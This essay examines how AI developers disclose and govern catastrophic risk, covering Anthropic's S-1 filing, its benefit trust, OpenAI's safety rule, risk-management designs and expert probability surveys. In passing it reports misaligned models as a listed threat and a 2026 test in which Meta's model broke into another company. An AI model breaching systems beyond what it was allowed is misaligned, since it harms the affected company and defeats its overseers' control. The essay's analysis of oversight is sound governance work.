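Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that Anthropic plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence, quoted at length in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". In it, Anthropic neither says that it shares those concerns nor gives a probability. The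 warning is milder than the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

OpenAI's risk factors are harder to compare because the company submitted its draft S-1 confidentially, so the public couldn't read it. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI submitted the draft in June 2026 and hadn't decided when to list.

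### How a disaster becomes a business risk

Anthropic's risk factors often start with harm to the world and end with a statement that it "could adversely affect" the company's business. Three of those that Ortutay describes work like this:

| Starting point | What may follow | Loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve faster than Anthropic can make them safe | Safety incidents and intervention by regulators | Damaged reputation and a weaker business |
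| Any developer's AI causes a serious incident | Public backlash and sweeping new rules for the industry | Costs and restrictions, even if Anthropic's models did nothing wrong |
| Data centers use scarce land, water and power | Local opposition, then new requirements or charges | Higher costs and less room to expand |

The second row covers more than an ordinary company would put in its risk register because it includes disasters that a competitor causes, but it still depends on the public blaming AI.

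A lawyer's risk factor for the blackout would probably mention lawsuits, an inquiry and lost contracts. It would be accurate, but it would read the same whether the blackout killed nobody or 200 people.

Investors could lose money from precautions against accidents as well as from accidents themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations.

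The warning about insurance comes closer to describing the size of the public harm. Anthropic writes that a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's existing insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

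Without insurance, the company would have to pay claims from its own assets, at its investors' expense. Once those assets were gone, there might be nobody left to pay victims, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Even if the company somehow kept that value after the disaster, it would cover only about a third of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

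### A second document for everyone else

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers harms such as job losses and rogue AI only insofar as they might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm other people.

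The new statement would be modeled on a register of AI harms that Chakravorti compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The register ranks its 103 entries by severity and records who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. Chakravorti has in mind people such as a Dutch resident whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through overreliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. According to Chakravorti, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of skills not at all. The new statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

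This resembles the impact half of the EU's double materiality rule. Part of Chakravorti's argument is that such costs may one day fall on shareholders. But where that is likely and the sums are large, existing rules already call for disclosure, so the case for a second document is stronger for harms that never become costs to the company. The register is also a weak model for catastrophes, because it draws on investigations, court cases and press reports about harm that people have already suffered, and so would have no entry for a pandemic that no model has yet caused.

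Anthropic's defenders can answer that the only legal purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors, and that the company covers public risks elsewhere. Its August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, twice the length of the prospectus's risk factors. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

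This is a good answer on catastrophes, at least for those three threats, but a poor one on the Kenyan worker and the Polish doctor. The two documents also carry different legal consequences if they mislead people. Investors who lose money because of a false prospectus can sue the company and its directors for their losses. If a developer misleads the public about catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a fine, but victims cannot sue under the law.

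### Directors who may count other people's losses

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

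In the opening example, a safeguard cost $50 million a year and saved the developer $10 million and outsiders $300 million. The directors of a public benefit corporation can openly buy it to protect outsiders. Directors of an ordinary company could often buy it without legal consequences too, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and the directors could say that it protects the brand.

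But the directors of a public benefit corporation can also decline to buy it. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where these directors meet the duty to balance if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The statute doesn't specify how much profit a life is worth or what chance of a blackout is too high.

People on the grid could not challenge the decision under this law, because directors owe them no enforceable duty. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A pension fund or a wealthy campaign group could afford that many, but it would still have to show that the directors' decision failed that lenient test.

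At least every two years, the company must also send its stockholders a statement that gives the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Since the board picks the standards, it could measure the company's safety work by the number of papers published. The statute doesn't require an outside audit, and the company has to publish the statement only if its own rules require it. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort and not results.

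A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had done so the year before.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation lets the company's board weigh externalities, for example when it decides whether to deploy a system. The company thought this wasn't enough, because the legal form permits directors to consider outsiders' interests but doesn't make them answerable to outsiders. It therefore set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time.

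The stock market listing added a special share for the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the two arrangements fit together:

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No say in daily management or strategy |
| The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Ends if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days |
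| Holders of ordinary voting shares | The other 49.9 percent | Decisive only if most of the founders can't agree |

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if Anthropic's trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board or replace directors, but they couldn't stop the release themselves.

Public investors who think a pause is too expensive can sell their shares, but they can't vote the directors out. This removes one source of commercial pressure, but others remain. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and Mills reports that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A long pause would leave the company paying for computers that earn it little. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, but has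 pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake.

Before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, can overrule it together. Outside investors therefore can't overrule it on their own. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

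### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions for the change. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a release, even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

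On paper, OpenAI's rule goes further than Anthropic's duty to balance. Anthropic's directors may weigh the $50 million safeguard against profit, while OpenAI's may not consider profit. But the rule applies only once somebody has classified the question as one of safety, and a launch date or a budget can look like an ordinary business matter. Directors who believe OpenAI is more careful than its rivals can also argue that competing serves the mission, because humanity is better off when OpenAI stays ahead, and staying ahead takes revenue.

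The attorneys general can object more easily than most outsiders because they act for the public and don't need to own shares. They would still have to show that the directors had considered something other than the mission, which would be difficult if the minutes referred only to humanity's interests.

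## One risk system or two for catastrophic AI harm (2022 to 2026)

OpenAI's rule for safety decisions applies only once someone recognizes that a decision is about safety, which depends partly on who in the company is looking for danger. Most large companies already have risk staff who track lawsuits, outages and fraud, and auditors who check their work. An AI developer could make the same people responsible for catastrophic harm, or it could build a second system with its own staff, risk scales and rules.

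### The case for one system

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) recommends that developers adopt the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Research and product managers would be responsible for the risks their models create, a chief risk officer's team would help and challenge them, and internal auditors would report to the board on the work of both groups. Schuett wants the model to prevent harm to people and society, and is less interested in lawsuits and lost reputation, which big technology companies' risk teams mostly watched for in 2022. Smaller research labs, which then included OpenAI, usually had neither a risk team nor internal auditors.

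Schuett thinks a company with a risk team should widen that team's duties, because adding a second team could blur who is responsible for what. For example, ordinary risk staff would see the theft of a model's weights as a loss of trade secrets, while a safety team would see it as a danger to the public. If each team assumed the other had checked who can copy the files, neither would check. In 2026, a test that an outside firm had set up wrongly let Meta's model break into another company. That incident also crossed the boundary between ordinary risk work and safety work, since ordinary risk staff normally handle suppliers' mistakes.

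Auditors might also discover documented safeguards that don't work in practice, and directors would depend less on executives for information. But there is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, and Schuett found no good study of whether it does. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics of the model say that second-line staff are too close to the people who make the profits and often lack the skills to challenge them.

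*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller system, in which the developer first sets a risk tolerance, the total risk that society is willing to accept from its models. The developer then turns this into pairs of measurements, one for what a model can do and one for how well the safeguards work. In the paper's fictional example, a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer can't reach that level, it has to stop development until it can.

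The rest of the proposal by Campos and colleagues resembles risk management at a bank or a manufacturer. They want a named owner for every risk, an ERM team, a risk register, a board committee, and both internal and external auditors. The chief risk officer would advise on risky decisions but not make them. They also want companies to disclose the risks their products pose to society as well as the risks to the company itself.

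Malcolm Murray, a co-author of that paper, points out in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a specific entity, such as a person or a company, whereas some of the most important AI harms are externalities. He would therefore borrow selectively from other industries. Banks have a person responsible for each type of risk and a committee where these people share information. Cybersecurity teams assess the attacker separately from the defenses. Environmental assessors record damage to health, nature and the economy side by side, which is the closest match for harm to society.

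These writers want to keep ERM's people and routines but change what those people measure. None of them would rate a catastrophe by the developer's losses.

### The case for two

Skeptics may doubt that a company would keep using the new measurements if it measures every other risk in lost profit. In an ordinary risk process, managers weigh a precaution against its cost. A six-month delay has a definite cost in sales, and the catastrophe it might prevent will probably never happen. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), ABC News predicts that pressure for profits after a stock market listing will test Anthropic's commitment to the public.

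Frequent small losses may also draw attention away from rare large ones. If a developer's service fails every month, its staff soon learn whether their repairs work, and they have figures to show the board. Staff who work to prevent catastrophes get no such feedback. A manager with one budget for both could in good faith favor work on outages because its progress is visible. And if staff compare the two by expressing a catastrophe as a loss to the firm, the company's assets cap the figure.

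Risks to the firm and risks to society also call for different remedies. ERM staff may insure a risk or accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, leaves both options out of its definition of mitigation because neither reduces the harm.

Supporters of a single system have a good reply to the objection about revenue, which is that a separate safety team would still need executives' consent to delay a launch. Executives may also find a small team outside the main reporting lines easier to ignore or cut. Campos and colleagues suggest doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, when stopping is cheaper and there is no release date to meet. Supporters could also argue that the cap comes from the scale, so a company can remove it without setting up a second department.

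Skeptics of a single system can answer that its rating scales tend to revert to measuring losses to the firm. Under COSO's guidance on social and environmental risks, staff look for harm to outsiders but then rate it by its effect on the company's strategy. A separate system can also have its own owners and auditors.

The arguments for one system mostly concern who does the work and who is told about it, while the arguments for two mostly concern the scale and the rule for deciding. A developer could therefore use the same staff, risk register and auditors for all its risks and still judge catastrophic risks by a separate rule. Ziosi and colleagues likewise looked for ways safety frameworks and risk management standards could reinforce each other.

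### What developers have set up

Microsoft has divided the work by type of harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, addresses threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. A broader governance program handles other AI risks, including those that depend on local laws and customs. The framework covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

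Staff rate a model low, medium, high or critical on these capabilities. A model that gave meaningful help to fairly unskilled criminals planning a destructive attack on a power grid would rate high. Microsoft would then have to lower the rating to medium or low before release, and if it couldn't, it would pause development and deployment. Microsoft has not yet decided how to rate models for loss of control or manipulation.

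The two systems meet at the top of the company. The executives responsible for the whole AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on release, and the framework is subject to the company's normal internal audit and board oversight. The recommendation they receive must also include an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft doesn't specify whose benefits count. If its own revenue counts, the company can again weigh risk against profit, though only for models that have already passed the first test.

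Anthropic also handles catastrophic risks separately, under a scaling policy with its own responsible officer. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Going public requires a company to adopt some standard forms of oversight. Companies listed in the United States need a board audit committee, whose main job is to oversee the accounts. The New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit function. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq, which has traditionally not required one.

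Internal audit seems to be the least developed part. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that developers obtain security certificates and hire outsiders to test particular models. They found little evidence that anyone checks a company's governance as a whole or whether the company follows its own safety framework. The EU's code of practice now requires signatories to make someone responsible for such checks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the checks.

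Gomez and colleagues compare three things auditors could examine. An audit of the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger but goes out of date as users find new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, lasts longer. An audit of governance lasts longest and costs least, but can't show what a model can do. Major models have come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would have to cover roughly three. Auditors would also need access to secrets that the company is trying to protect.

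### Three designs for one catastrophe

The developer in the earlier example has $500 billion in assets and $20 billion in annual profit. Its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of damage to outsiders and wipe out everything the developer owns. Service outages also cost the developer $600 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would reduce the annual chance of the catastrophe to 1 in 10,000.

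In the first design, staff convert the catastrophe into a loss to the firm. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the catastrophe ranks below the outages. The safeguard would save the firm only $450 million a year, so the developer releases the model without it.

The second design adds a public-harm scale to the same register. The board now sees that the catastrophe ranks first on this scale, with an expected public loss of $5 billion a year. The safeguard would prevent $4.5 billion of that loss. If the developer paid out all its assets as damages, $450 million of the saving would go to the firm and $4.05 billion to victims who would otherwise receive nothing. The board would therefore buy the safeguard if it valued a dollar of outsiders' losses at 38 cents or more of the firm's own money, but the scale doesn't specify what value to use.

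The third design sets a limit on public harm that nobody may waive for commercial reasons. The expected-impact rule, which the Federal Reserve used for bank capital, can supply a number if the developer has a tolerable risk to compare with. Suppose it uses the fictional tolerance from Campos and colleagues, a 1 percent yearly chance of $500 million in damage. The catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad, so its probability must be 10,000 times lower:

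1% × ($500 million / $5 trillion) = 0.0001%, or 1 in a million a year.

The model exceeds this limit by a factor of 1,000, and by a factor of 100 even with the safeguard.

| | Convert to firm loss | Add a public-harm scale | Set a public-harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board sees | $500 million a year | $5 billion a year, beside the firm's $500 million | A risk 1,000 times the limit |
| Rank against outages | Below them | Above them on public harm | Irrelevant to release |
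| The $2 billion safeguard | Not worth buying | Depends on the board's values | Not enough |
| Release | Yes, without the safeguard | The board decides | No |

A limit can also block a model that would do more good than harm. With the safeguard, the expected public loss falls to $500 million a year. If the model gave its users $20 billion a year in benefits, the benefits of release would far exceed the expected loss. A defender of the limit could argue that the users and the victims are different people, and that nobody can be confident in an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Some developers might reply that the same doubt applies to the limit of 1 in a million, since no test could show that a model meets it.

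A developer can combine the second and third designs, much as British safety regulators combine a limit with a cost test. It would first rule out any model above the limit, then use the public-harm scale to choose further safeguards for the models that pass. It would still need the firm-loss figure to plan its finances.

### Estimating an event that has never happened

All three designs need a probability. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking a catastrophe into steps, such as the four tasks criminals would have to complete to cause the blackout, and asking experts how likely each step is, given what the model can do. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors multiply across the steps. If the experts underestimated each of the four probabilities by a factor of three, the final figure would be 81 times too low.

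*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave reasons for their ratings, saw one another's answers and could revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safeguards, they put five of the risks above 10 percent.

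Spread evenly over the five years, 21.5 percent is about 4.7 percent a year, or 47 times the 1 in 1,000 in the example, but the two figures measure different things. The survey covered all the world's AI developers, and it defined a catastrophe as more than $100 billion in losses, a fiftieth of $5 trillion, or more than a million deaths. At the value US policymakers place on a life, a million deaths would be worth $10 trillion, so the survey's two main thresholds differ by a factor of 100. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would overstate the total.

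The survey's 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval reflects only uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the experts could all be wrong together. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could push a risk above or below 10 percent.

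Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry more about disasters that nobody has thought of. They propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The groups would then repeat the process with new stories. American terrorism insurance offers a partial precedent. A federal program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, although no such attack had happened. But the insurers didn't have to estimate the attack's probability, which is the harder part for AI.

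The mathematics borrows from insurance. If a kind of catastrophe happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, the expected yearly loss is *λξ*. An analyst who relies on past events might still think of this catastrophe with probability *π*. On average, the analyst's estimate will be too low by

(1 − *π*)*λξ*.

For the $5 trillion catastrophe, *λξ* is $5 billion a year. If *π* is 0.2, the analyst misses $4 billion of it.

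Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. That may be too optimistic, since underwriters who have read the same reports could all err in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that the exercise could make people overconfident about risks they haven't imagined, or that anxious participants could inflate the estimates. The underwriters must also decide how far to generalize from a story. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is almost impossible, so they have to judge how many similar attacks it represents.

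These numbers are too rough for a precise cost-benefit calculation, but they may be good enough for a limit, because the developer needs to know only whether the model is above or below it. Even if the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from this one model were only a thousandth of the survey's 4.7 percent, it would still be 47 times the limit of 1 in a million. To conclude that the model is within the limit, a skeptic would have to believe that the experts overestimate the risk by more than a factor of 1,000.

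### Who should set the limit

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should, in principle, set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Governments already set it in the nuclear industry. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must keep each reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and its chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. The two countries use similar technology, which suggests that the limit is partly a political choice.

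A state has some advantages in making that choice. It loses no sales when a model is late, and many of the people at risk can vote in its elections. It can also bind every developer in its territory at once, so none falls behind a domestic rival by waiting. This matters if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's prospectus rules out the company slowing the frontier on its own.

But a government may know less about a new model than the company that built it, and it can't bind foreign developers or give a vote to foreigners who might be harmed. It may itself want to win the race. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the American and Chinese governments expect to manage AI's risks as they appear rather than restrain development in advance. In other industries, governments have often acted only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, two years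 after the Teton Dam failed.

The experts in the survey gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable.

Campos and colleagues want each developer to consult the public and write down its own risk limit until a regulator sets one. Every developer already accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is. A company can rewrite its own limit, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A board could make it harder to change the limit for commercial reasons by setting it before the final training run, when nobody yet knows whether the model will meet it.
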